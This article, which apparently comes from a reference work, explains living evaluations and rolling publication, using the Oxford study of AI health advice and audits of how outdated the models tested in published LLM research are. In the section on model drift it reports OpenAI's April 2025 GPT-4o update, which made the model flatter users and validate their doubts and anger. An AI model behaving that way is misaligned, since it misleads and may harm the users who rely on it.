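# Living evaluations and rolling publication for fast-changing AI systems

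## What a living evaluation is and why ordinary publication is too slow for AI

A living evaluation is a test of an AI system that its authors rerun or update under stated rules and publish as a series of dated versions. It is meant to keep pace with developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, who release new models every few months. A study of one model can take a year or more to plan, run, review and publish, so many published findings describe a model that its developer has already replaced. In rolling publication, authors release results in successive versions instead of one final paper, with review before, between or after the versions.

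The mismatch drew press attention in February 2026, when *Nature Medicine* published a University of Oxford study of AI health advice, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and pick one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups could consult an LLM: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

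When the researchers pasted the full scenario into the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and named relevant conditions more often. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The researchers concluded that none of the three models was ready for direct patient care.

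By then ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.2 and Meta had released Llama 4. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, pointed out how old the tested models were, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. An OpenAI spokesperson similarly objected that the company had phased out the tested model and that its current ones were significantly better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times.

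Whether the objection succeeds depends on what went wrong in the experiment. If the models had lacked medical knowledge, a better-informed successor (a later model from the same developer and product line) would probably fix the problem. But GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the whole scenario. "The problem was interaction with people," the senior author, Adam Mahdi, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. OpenAI reports that its current models are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, which might draw out the missing symptoms. However, that figure comes from the company's internal data and doesn't measure whether people then make better decisions. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but called it unclear whether real users would benefit, a question that only a rerun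 with people could settle.

Outside researchers usually start after a model's release, so ignoring studies of superseded models would discard most of their work and leave the developers' own figures unchallenged. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that independent, peer-reviewed studies are needed because the only checks on AI development are internal to the companies. In the dataset behind *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), developers reported 87% of their own evaluation results at the model's release. According to the same paper, late results are less useful in practice because a model may have spread widely before anyone can act on them.

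Leaving out human participants can save time, but it would have missed the main finding of the study by Bean and colleagues. Researchers usually compare models on a benchmark, a set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, which can be quick to run. Bean and colleagues tested models on 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while people using that model scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The team also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients found a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did, and their scores on a scenario had no relation to how real people did on it.

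### One evaluation from start to finish

Mahdi argued in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) that AI systems need testing with real users, just as new medications need clinical trials. The comparison applies to rigour but not to timing, because a drug is still the same molecule when its trial ends. The Oxford study shows at which points an AI model can change while researchers are studying it.

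In the design stage, three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, and four others listed the plausible diagnoses. After three small pilots, the team preregistered the study, filing a time-stamped public record of their hypotheses, design and planned analysis before seeing any results. A new model released at this stage disrupts the study little, because the scenarios do not depend on it and the researchers can still change the plan.

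The experiment ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024. The researchers reached the models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Developers offer some models there as snapshots, which are fixed, dated builds. By contrast, a company can change the model behind a product name such as "ChatGPT" at any time. If that happens halfway through an experiment, early and late participants have used different systems, and the average result describes neither system. The Oxford team had a milder problem when some requests timed out and they had to replace 98 participants. They then changed their stopping rule from exactly 300 participants per group to 600 responses per group. Readers can see the change because the original rule is on the public record.

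A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. For choosing the right course of action, the comparison between GPT-4o users and the control group gave a p-value of 0.683, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. Researchers commonly call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The team also checked whether people with an LLM judged their scenarios to be more urgent than the control group did, and got p-values of 0.023 for GPT-4o, 0.072 for Llama 3 and 0.366 for Command R+. The GPT-4o result looks significant by itself, but making three comparisons raises the likelihood that at least one will fall below 0.05 by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by three, to about 0.017. Bean and colleagues treated none of the three results as significant. Reporting only the GPT-4o comparison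 would have been p-hacking, which means trying several analyses, data cuts or stopping points and reporting the one that looks significant.

In April 2025, Bean and colleagues posted a preprint, a public version of the paper that no journal had yet reviewed. Nature Medicine received the manuscript on 4 May. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, so the tested model had a successor before any reviewer saw the study.

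In peer review, independent specialists criticise a manuscript and advise the journal's editor, and the authors then revise it. In this case, the process lasted until 22 October 2025, and GPT-5 came out during it, on 7 August. Switching to a newer model at that point would have meant recruiting new participants. After acceptance, authors can usually only add a note or start a new version.

| Stage of the Oxford study | Dates | Length |
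|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 21 August to 14 October 2024 | 54 days |
| Analysis and writing | to 4 May 2025 | 202 days |
| Peer review and revision | to 22 October 2025 | 171 days |
| Acceptance to publication | to 9 February 2026 | 110 days |

The experiment took 54 days, and everything after it took 483 days. The 1,298 participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, not counting staff time and platform charges. The scenarios, code and data are now public, so repeating the experiment on a newer model looks like a much smaller job than publishing it was the first time.

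This delay is typical. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications comparing LLMs and found a median of 474 days between the release of the newest model a study tested and the study's publication. Randomised trials like Oxford's tend to be slower still. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for the median preprint.

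After a paper is published, other researchers may include it in a systematic review, which gathers and appraises all the studies on a question using a method set in advance. They may also combine its results statistically with those of other studies, which is called a meta-analysis. A finding about GPT-4o can then become part of an average for "LLMs" years after GPT-4o is no longer available.

### The four things that can change

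"Keeping an evaluation up to date" can mean several jobs, because four things go out of date separately: the model, the settings and product around it, the test questions, and the body of studies.

When a new **model** comes out, the usual response is to repeat the same test on it, either in full or as a bridge test, a small, planned rerun of part of a study to see whether the conclusion still holds. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* repeated a full test across 16 ChatGPT models, giving each the same 45 patient descriptions ten times, for 7,200 answers in all. Using the same cases makes the models easy to compare, but the study had no human users, so it cannot show whether the Oxford problem persists.

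The settings and product can change while the model's name stays the same. A test's configuration includes the prompt, how much the model reasons before answering, the tools it can use and how the software samples its answers. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, where a request that set off the safeguards could go to a different model, Opus 4.8. Researchers who wait for a new model name before rerunning a test would miss a change like this. Iacono therefore proposes that authors commit to update triggers, which are events or dates fixed in advance that oblige them to look again, and that these include changes in tools or routing as well as new models. The comparison group can also go out of date. Bean and colleagues mention that AI summaries in search results were still in limited use when they collected the data for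 their Oxford study. A control group that searches the web today may be reading AI answers, so a rerun of the study would need new controls as well as a new chatbot.

Test questions become less useful once they are public, because models can train on them and a high score may then reflect memory. A living benchmark deals with this by regularly adding, retiring or replacing questions. *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark built from medical case reports, replaces its entire question set every January and July with cases from the preceding six months. A model's January and July scores could differ only because the questions changed, so *LiveClin* retests existing models alongside new ones in each round.

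Researchers continually update a living systematic review as other groups publish relevant new evidence, but they don't rerun the experiments. If every available trial tested a model from two years ago, the review can only summarize results for models that old, however often it is updated.

### What each update puts at risk

A second Nature Medicine study, from NYU Langone in New York, was updated with newer models during review but still fell behind by the time it was published. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared two AI products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the three general models did better. They posted the preprint and submitted the paper on 1 December 2025. When the journal published it on 12 June 2026, the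 general models in it were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. A preprint from the same month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), already had results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Six months of review substantially improved the study. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that OpenAI had built one of the two benchmarks, that an OpenAI model was the only grader, and that an OpenAI model had scored among the best. No doctor had checked any answers blind. In response, the researchers collected 100 real questions that clinicians had asked a chatbot at NYU Langone and had 12 physicians rate the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62 on a four-point scale, and the two clinical products averaged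 3.24 and 3.17. The study would have lacked this comparison if it had been published without review, and two outside experts told Spichak it was the most compelling part.

But the same reviewer also asked the authors to address the change of models between rounds, reasonably, because they had chosen the replacements after seeing the first results. The choice also involved some judgement, since Opus 4.6 belongs to Anthropic's more capable line and is not just a later Sonnet. The swap probably did not create the finding, because the general models led in both rounds and the blinded physicians agreed, but it could have if the result had been closer. A team that reruns its test on every release and submits whichever version comes out best is p-hacking across time, and a reader who sees only the final paper cannot tell.

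Each update therefore makes a result more current, but it also gives researchers another chance to pick a favourable result or skip a check. Automated grading is much easier to repeat than a review by a panel of 12 physicians, so a hurried update of the NYU study would most likely keep the automated grading, which the reviewer trusted least. The "stated rules" in the definition of a living evaluation limit both risks. They must set out, before the next model arrives, what triggers a rerun, which models it includes and which checks every version must pass. Iacono adds that the original analysis should stay available next to each update, including updates that weaken or reverse it.

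## How old the tested models are when studies appear, and where the delay arises

Three audits from 2026 measured how far published research on LLMs lags behind the models. Two measured model age, the time from the release of the newest model a study tested to the study's publication. The third measured the capability gap, the difference in measured ability between the model a study tested and the best one available at the time. All three found a large delay. Most of it builds up before a journal receives the manuscript, which limits what faster peer review could achieve.

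### Model age

The median model age in *When Technology Outruns Science* was 474 days, but ages varied widely, with the middle half of the publications between 284 and 721 days. The author, Irene Gabashvili, included publications from January 2023 to 28 November 2026 that compared LLMs with each other, with people or with a reference standard. Of the 1,845 publications, 1,622 were journal articles and 143 were preprints. Gabashvili also checked whether the developer had released a successor to the tested model before the study appeared.

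| Year | Publications | Median model age | Age exceeded by the oldest tenth | Share published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 days | 365 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 days | 654 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 days | 996 days | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 732 | 531 days | 1,295 days | 97.0% |

The last column leaves out the few publications whose model had no identifiable successor. Part of the rise after 2023 was unavoidable, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and researchers publishing in 2023 had few older chatbots to test.

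Kim and colleagues (2026) found similar results in medicine. According to Gabashvili, the 5,343 medical papers on generative AI that they examined had a median model age of 14.2 months, and a newer release was already available for 94% of the papers. The 1,426 health-related publications in Gabashvili's own collection have the same median, even though the two samples came from different searches.

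In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched PubMed, an index of medical research, and found 11,628 records on LLMs from January 2023 to June 2026. They could calculate the lag between a model's release and the study's publication for the 5,775 records that named a model in the title or abstract. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

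Some of that rise would have happened even if researchers had never changed their habits, because a line of models with no new releases gets one quarter older every quarter. The team calculated that the lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if studies had kept testing the same mix of models as in 2023. The lag actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, compared with 0.753 in this calculation, so switching to newer models offset about 56% of the ageing (1 − 0.329/0.753). Medical researchers are therefore moving to newer models, but at little more than half the rate needed to stop the lag from growing.

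### The capability gap

Model age is a rough guide to how outdated a test is, because developers often release a strong model and a cheaper, weaker one on the same day, and progress is faster in some years than in others. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) therefore measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks into one number per model.

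Epoch AI combines benchmark scores using item response theory rather than a simple average, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them. The method, also used to compare students who sat different exams, estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places all other models relative to these two. The April 2026 version, which Gringras and Salahshoor used, covers about 165 models and draws on benchmarks in coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools.

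Only differences between scores have a meaning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, for example, so they are 7.9 points apart. The capability gap of a paper is such a difference:

capability gap = ECI of the best model available on the test date − ECI of the best model the paper tested

Gringras and Salahshoor started from 112,303 records dated January 2022 to April 2026 in OpenAlex, an open index of research. They used an LLM to pick out the 18,574 papers that tested a named LLM on a practical task, and could calculate the gap to the best available model for 12,668 of them. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About one paper in six had tested the best model available. Because a gap measured this way can hardly be negative, its size and growth matter more than its being above zero.

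The gap between the best available model and the models in published papers grew by 4.07 points a year. Over roughly the same period, the best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in published papers improved by roughly 8 points a year. In papers from 2025 and early 2026, the best model tested was most often GPT-4o, followed closely by GPT-4.

The index measures general ability, so it may rank a specialised medical model too low, although almost none of the 12,668 papers had a specialised model as their best one. It also uses each model's best score under any settings, so a paper that tested a model with its reasoning switched off would look closer to the frontier than it was. The gap was also positive and growing on two other scales, one of them Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers.

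### Missing test dates and version names

To calculate the gap, Gringras and Salahshoor needed the date of each test, but only 18.4% of the 4,757 papers whose full text they could check gave one. For the rest, they assumed a test date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. The calculated gap depends heavily on this assumption.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth per year |
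|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The 180-day rule can be wrong by many months. Bean and colleagues reported the dates of their Oxford study of AI health advice. If they had not, the rule would have placed the experiment on 13 August 2025, ten months after the last participant finished and six days after the release of GPT-5. The audit would then have compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, which did not exist during the experiment.

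Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. This is close to the 3.83 points in the last row of the table, which suggests many researchers ran their tests well over 180 days before publication. But these papers also differ from the rest. Papers with accessible full text are more often medical and more often from 2023 and 2024, and the median gap was 2.21 points for 2024 papers, compared with 14.01 for papers from 2025 onwards. Researchers who record their test dates may also choose their models more carefully. Gringras and Salahshoor did not separate these explanations, so the typical gap at the time of testing could be well below 10.45 points.

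Vague model names cause a similar problem. Many papers say they tested "ChatGPT" without naming the model behind it. Gringras and Salahshoor counted these cases as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early, weak model. They could check this assumption in 189 such papers where the full text named the actual OpenAI model. It had overstated the gap in 119 of them, made no difference in 70, and never understated it. Excluding all papers with an unspecified "ChatGPT" lowers the median gap to 7.49 points. Counting each one as the best model that ChatGPT offered at the time lowers it to 2.21 points.

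The estimated growth of the gap depends much less on the study's assumptions than its estimated size does. The gap widens by 3.4 to 4.4 points a year under every treatment of "ChatGPT", and it still widens under every assumed test date.

### Before and after submission

Gabashvili split the model age of journal articles into two parts:

age at publication = age at submission + time from submission to publication

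For the Oxford study, the first part lasted 356 days, including the 100 days between GPT-4o's release and the start of the experiment. The journal stage added 281 days, for a total of 637.

Gabashvili could split the delay at submission for 545 articles with usable submission dates. The median model was 299 days old at submission, and the median time from submission to publication was 137 days. These medians need not add up to the median total, because each may come from a different article. In 77% of the articles, the delay before submission was longer than the delay after it.

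Of these articles, 494 appeared after the tested model had a successor. For 398 of them (80.6%), the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript, as with the Oxford study.

Faster review could have only a limited effect. Gabashvili could identify a successor to the tested model for 538 of the articles, and only 44 of those came out before the successor did. If journals had published every article on the day they received it, 140 would have come out before the successor. The other 398 would still have been about a model that already had one.

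Most of the difference in model age between articles also arose before submission. Within each publication year, Gabashvili compared the quarter of articles with the youngest models to the quarter with the oldest. At publication, the mean model age was 220 days in the youngest quarter and 939 days in the oldest, a difference of 719 days. At submission, the difference was already 606 days, or 84.3% of the total.

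Faster review would help most when researchers test models soon after release. The journal stage made up 43% of the mean model age in the quarter of studies with the youngest models, but only 22% in the quarter with the oldest. Review can cancel much of the advantage of testing a new model within weeks, but speeding it up can't make a study current if the model was already two years old when the study began.

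Besides research, the time before submission includes any wait before the researchers began and any reviews at journals that rejected the paper, because an article normally shows only the date its final journal received it. Faster review at every journal could therefore save more time than an estimate based on the 137 days alone. No one has measured how the time before submission divides among research, waiting and earlier reviews.

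Careful testing does not obviously explain the delay. At submission or preprint posting, the median model was 275 days old in complex evaluations and 266 days old in basic ones. It was 315 days old when people graded the answers and 261 days old when software did. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, chance could easily explain the gap between human and automated grading (p = 0.45), but only 60 studies clearly relied on human graders, too few to rule out a substantial effect.

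Preprints avoid the journal stage, and their authors also seem to test newer models. The median model was 218 days old when authors posted a preprint, compared with 299 days when a journal received a manuscript. After adjusting for the year and how the papers were found, Gabashvili put the difference at 109 days (95% confidence interval 66 to 152). The preprints and journal articles were mostly different studies, so this does not show that posting a preprint makes a team faster. The difference disappeared in a more detailed analysis that also adjusted for which model each study tested. However, the model and the date together determine the model's age, so that adjustment left little difference to detect.

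### Why randomised trials test older models

Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the model in a typical randomised trial, which assigns participants to groups by chance, was 4.6 quarters older than the models in their comparison group of other empirical studies published at the same time. An obvious explanation is that trials take longer, because researchers need ethical approval and have to recruit and follow participants.

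Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the choice of model matters more. They called a model family discontinued if its latest release came before 2024. Of the 58 trials with a calculable lag, 62% had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. The other 22 trials tested families that were still receiving releases, and their models were no older than those in other kinds of study (difference 0.02 quarters, 95% confidence interval −0.50 to 0.55). If this is right, researchers could make trials much more current just by choosing a current model.

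But the evidence is weak, both because it rests on only 22 trials and because of how the team measured lag. The team identified model families, not exact models, and dated each family by its newest release at the time of publication. The Oxford trial tested GPT-4o, released in the second quarter of 2024, and appeared in the first quarter of 2026, an actual lag of seven quarters. The team's data put GPT-4o in the GPT-4 family, whose newest release was GPT-4.1 in the second quarter of 2025, so the recorded lag is only three quarters. Because this method removes much of the delay that a long trial would cause, it could hardly have shown that trials of current families are slow.

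The 62% figure is uncertain too. The team's software counted "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, which is on its list of discontinued families. The published rule also counts "ChatGPT-4" as GPT-3.5, because it matches "GPT-4" only as a separate word. This error probably affects trials most, since only half of them specified a version, the lowest share of any type of experiment. The choice of model and the length of trials probably both contribute to the lag, but these data cannot show how much each contributes.

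### Why model age levelled off while the capability gap grew

The median model age fell slightly between 2025 and 2026, from 557 to 531 days, while Gringras and Salahshoor reported a capability gap growing by 4.07 points a year. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the growth rate is an average over several years up to April 2026, and median model age more than doubled over most of that time.

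The levelling off is probably real, because it also appears among papers from new searches alone, where the median was 537 days in 2025 and 523 in 2026. In the full set, it could have been an artefact of a change in how Gabashvili found the papers. Almost all those from 2023 and 2024 came from existing systematic reviews, whereas all but 8 of the 732 from 2026 came from new searches. The earlier rise is less certain, because only 15 papers from 2023 and 2024 came from new searches.

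The median can also stay stable while the number of very outdated studies grows. The 90th percentile of model age at publication rose from 996 days in 2025 to 1,295 in 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor counted 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 in which the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, although most of these papers said only "ChatGPT" and may have used a newer model.

Tested models can get older while the capability gap narrows. Between 2023 and 2024, their median age nearly doubled, but the median gap fell from 12.63 points to 2.21. In 2023, many researchers tested GPT-3.5 although GPT-4, which scores 12.63 points higher, was already available. In 2024, the most common choice was GPT-4, and for much of the relevant period the best alternatives were probably only slightly better. The gap then widened again as developers released much stronger models, including ones that reason at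 length before answering.

The same delay therefore leaves a tested model further behind when progress is faster. At 12.5 points a year, a model that was the best when released would be about 18 points behind the new best model after 531 days. Successors are also arriving sooner. The share of studies published after the release of a successor to the tested model rose from 91.9% in 2025 to 97.0% in 2026, even though the median model age fell.

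Scientists also take up and drop models faster than they used to. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them and counted the papers that used a model in their method. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and use of models released in 2023 peaked after about a year and a half. With each later release year, the time to the peak was 27% shorter, and the period in which use stayed above half its peak was 23% shorter. Newer models have had less time to show a late peak, which may exaggerate the trend, but the trend held when Trišović varied the minimum age of the models included. A study published 474 days after the release of a typical 2023 model would appear shortly before scientific use of that model began to decline.

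A study's findings can still be true when the models it tested are no longer at the frontier, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out. People may keep using an old model after its successor is released, and the successor may not be better at the task in question. Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, as one might expect if outdated models were making AI look bad. They found no clear difference (−0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). None of the three audits repeated any of the original tests on newer models, so it is unknown how many of the published conclusions would change.

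## Recording which system was tested and how far the result reaches

To check whether a published conclusion holds for a newer model, researchers need to know exactly which system was tested and which systems the conclusion was meant to cover. Few papers give enough detail. Authors often name only a product or a model family, and developers can change the system behind either name without telling anyone.

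### Why a product name does not identify a system

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The drop seemed to confirm many users' suspicion that the model was getting worse.

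But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, therefore tested the snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they reported that the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that its ability had. Developers do not repeat pre-training, which takes months and gives a model its abilities, but they regularly fine-tune the model afterwards, which changes how it responds.

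Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own. On the mixed set, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, roughly chance, and the June snapshot called almost every number composite. It had also stopped showing its working, although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

The two teams used different composites, which seems to explain how a model that always guessed "prime" in one test reached 84.0% accuracy in the other. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about four in five composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a prime factor below 30. The March snapshot could apparently recognise easy composites but not hard ones. Whether or not GPT-4's ability had changed, the same prompt gave very different results on the two snapshots, and researchers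 who wrote only "GPT-4" in 2023 could have tested either.

Developers have continued to change models under a fixed name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year. The update of 25 April 2025, which the company did not proactively announce, made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. A researcher who tested ChatGPT's replies to distressed users that weekend would have measured a system that existed for only a few days.

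A product can also change while the model inside it stays the same. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, then reversed this on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. From 16 to 20 April, an added instruction to keep answers short lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. The changes did not affect programs that used the same models through the API. A team that tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February could therefore have got different results from a team that tested it there in March, even though both named the model correctly.

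Using the API removes some of these problems, but an API name can be an alias that the developer can point to a newer snapshot at any time. For example, "gpt-5-chat-latest" points to whatever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through such an alias twice, two months apart. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

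Even a fixed snapshot may change its behavior, because the provider can change the software and hardware that run it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) documents a change in a Claude model whose identifier Anthropic describes as fixed. In June, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the repeated trials. When the researchers later tried to recreate the set-up, it reasoned first in all of them. One component of the bias they were measuring had halved and another had stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

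To find out how common such changes are, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models. An LLM writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. The team sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the team compared averages from two adjacent windows of 24 samples:

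S = average, over all tokens, of |mean log probability in window 1 − mean log probability in window 2|

They flagged a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

The average was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an experiment as long as the Oxford study of AI health advice (54 days) would have about a 12% chance of a suspected change occurring during it. No provider confirmed a change, and the method cannot show whether the answers got better or worse. Monitoring an endpoint this way would cost only about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so researchers could easily do it alongside an experiment, provided the endpoint returns its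 probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

For other endpoints, researchers can repeat a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers over time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to one model hosted by several companies and found that its stability differed substantially between hosts. The record should therefore also name the host.

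### What a study should record

Two proposals from 2026 list what authors should report, and they overlap heavily. Iacono proposes a set of fields called "Model Facts". Gringras and Salahshoor, who measured the capability gap in published research, propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI.

| What to record | Why a reader needs it | Model Facts | VERSIO-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model identifier | Snapshots can share a name | Yes | Yes |
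| Provider and access route | Hosts differ, and so do chat products and APIs | Yes | Yes |
| Test dates | The system can change under a fixed identifier | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning mode and effort | Defaults change, and more reasoning usually helps | Effort | Both |
| Prompts | Small changes in wording can alter scores | System prompt | Prompting strategy |
| Tools and retrieval | A model with web search is a different system | Yes | Yes |
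| Scaffolding (software that guides the model through a task) | It can affect both cost and success | No | Yes |
| Sampling settings and number of runs | Answers vary from run to run | Yes | Yes |
| Model used as a grader | A different grader may give different scores | Yes | No |
| Region, context handling and cost | They affect what the system does and who can repeat the test | Yes | No |
| Model tier and reason for choosing it | A cheap model may say little about the best one | No | Yes |
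| Comparison group | A score means little without something to compare it with | No | Yes |
| Match between conclusion and evidence | Readers need to know how far the result reaches | No | Yes |

VERSIO-AI also asks authors to state whether their claim covers the best available models, models in ordinary use, or only one tier.

Neither list has a separate entry for the harness, the code that runs a benchmark and scores the answers, although it can greatly affect the scores. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores from nominally identical tests can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Hugging Face researchers investigated conflicting scores for the same Llama model on the same benchmark and found that the testers had used different harnesses.

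Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items: the model identifier, the declared scope of the claim and, where relevant, the reasoning mode. Their separate specification of the checklist instead requires the identifier and the test date, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The evidence on drift supports requiring the date. An alias such as "gpt-5-chat-latest" could arguably count as a model identifier under the first rule, but without a date nobody could tell which snapshot it pointed to.

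Medicine already has reporting guidelines for LLM studies. TRIPOD-LLM, with 19 main items and 50 subitems, grew out of a guideline for clinical prediction models and covers a model's development, validation and intended use. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that it leaves out most of the configuration of an off-the-shelf model. MI-CLEAR-LLM covers more of what researchers need to rerun a study, including the model version, query date, exact prompts, web access and the handling of randomness. Ko and colleagues (2025) used it to audit 159 papers in leading medical journals, all published before reasoning settings arrived with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Checklists therefore also need updating as models gain new settings.

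### How often papers give these details

Iacono audited 40 papers and reports from July 2025 to July 2026, chosen to cover many tasks and types of publication. Only seven identified the tested system by a dated snapshot or something equally precise. IBM Research describes a larger source called Every Eval Ever, a public database that converts benchmark results from many formats into one. It allows blank fields, so missing details are easy to count.

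| Detail | How often reported | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% | Full texts checked by Gringras and Salahshoor |
| Test date | 50.9% | Medical papers checked by Ko and colleagues |
| Temperature (the randomness setting) | Under 25% | Every Eval Ever |
| Reasoning mode | 21.2% | 524 full texts on models that can reason |
| Test date | 18.4% | 4,757 full texts checked by Gringras and Salahshoor |
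| Precise model identifier | 7 of 40 | Iacono's audit |
| Web access | 6.3% | Medical papers checked by Ko and colleagues |
| Tool use | 5.6% | Full texts on models that can use tools |
| Serving platform | 2% | Every Eval Ever |

These rates come from different kinds of paper, so small differences between them mean little. Ko and colleagues found a model version in 96.9% of the papers they examined, which seems to contradict Iacono's 7 in 40. Iacono did not count a family name such as "GPT-4o" as precise, so Ko and colleagues probably applied a looser standard. Iacono also chose the 40 records by hand and coded them alone, so the count cannot be used to estimate the rate for the whole field.

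Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 36 of 3,052 full texts (1.2%) reported every applicable configuration detail. The share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Papers in medicine reported test dates more often (28%) than papers in coding (5%). Dates are equally easy to record in both fields, so the gap suggests that a field's habits affect reporting.

A good record distinguishes between information the authors could not see and information they did not write down. Iacono wrote the audit in two days with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in ChatGPT and filled in Model Facts for that process. ChatGPT did not show the exact model build or how it routed requests, so Iacono left those fields blank. Other fields, such as session times, were blank because Iacono had not logged the details.

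### How quickly different claims go out of date

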